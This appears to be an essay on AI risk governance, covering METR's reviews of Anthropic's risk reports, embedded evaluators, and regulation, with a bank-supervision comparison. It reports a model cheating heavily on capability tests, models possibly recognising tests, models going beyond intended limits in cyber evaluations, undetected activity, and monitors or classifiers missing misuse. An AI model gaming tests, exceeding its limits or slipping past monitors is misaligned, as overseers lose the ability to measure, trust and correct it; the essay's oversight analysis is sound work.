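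Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

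A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is able to, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model would not try, because it may recognize the test, and METR had doubts about the monitoring. The best remaining reason for thinking the risk was low was the model's limited ability. If the chances of the three conditions were 2%, 20% and 50%, to use invented numbers, the overall risk would be 0.2%. If a new model raised the first to 50% and nothing else changed, the risk would be 5%. The same report would then no longer be reassuring, even if the staff were just as careful as before.

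METR (2026) found Anthropic's reasoning too weak before Jurkovic and colleagues did. In May, it reviewed the part of the company's February report on the risk from models that automate research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, which detect dangerous uses of a model, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security consequences.

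Having risk staff did not guarantee an adequate assessment. But Anthropic's staff disclosed the gap in the classifier and wrote the detailed argument that METR criticized. A company without such staff would have given METR less to review, and METR might have found fewer problems as a result.

Anthropic has since given METR far more access. In October it let six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team does, and gave up any veto over their published analysis of risk, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

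The extra access made METR's conclusions better informed but harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered.

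### What outsiders need from insiders

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an outside test can depend on information from the company. METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that the model could complete half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR (2026) trusted neither figure, and it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge whether the model was dangerously capable.

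METR was also somewhat reassured by OpenAI's monitoring, which had detected incidents that the company then shared. But the monitoring was already failing. Within a month, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which followed months of undetected activity. METR had warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information.

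Having evaluators inside the company should reduce this dependence, because METR can now look for incidents itself, but it does not make the access permanent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small to check Anthropic and too closely connected to its staff, and that the company could withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Its published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but they don't solve the problems of its size and authority.

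Outside assessment is a young field, and few groups can do it rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could mislead people about two leading companies at once. Outside evaluators also need good security. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond their intended limits during cyber evaluations at two external testing partners.

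After an assessor finds a problem, someone at the company must fix it. If METR discovered that OpenAI's monitors miss a certain kind of deception, an employee would have to improve the monitors, check whether the same behaviour occurred in other training runs, and make sure the next run uses the improved monitors. Six months later, another training method might cause the problem to return. A permanent team would remember what to look for, but the outside assessors may have left. Outside assessors may also be too slow for some decisions. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, but OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning that it might be Critical.

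### Do legal duties rebuild the capacity?

Supporters of regulation can reply that companies need competent staff to meet their legal duties, and will rehire if they have cut too many. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back into its risk assessment through the document it wrote for Californian and European law. The European code also requires companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four it lists, which gives some legal backing to work that product teams tend to neglect. A company that had to send the AI Office a detailed report on each model would struggle to write one without people who understood the tests.

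The argument is strongest where a regulator can judge the quality of the work and the penalty is large, as in Europe. In California, a company could meet many of its duties with a small group that collected test results and wrote reports, while nobody improved the tests. An office required by law can also end up with no staff, as happened to the pandemic office that Congress required in the White House. If regulators make companies rebuild their teams, they will probably act only after something has gone wrong, and new staff will need time to learn what the old team knew.

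The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would strengthen outside assessment by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The companies could no longer choose their own assessors or end the evaluators' access at will. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors check the work of a bank's own risk staff but do not replace them.

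Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had outside supervisors but went without a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, roughly three times the average for similar banks, but had been too slow to force it to act. A run by depositors was the immediate cause of the collapse, and a new chief risk officer might not have prevented it. Still, although the supervisors had legal powers that METR and Apollo lack, they had to wait for the bank's managers to fix the problems they found.
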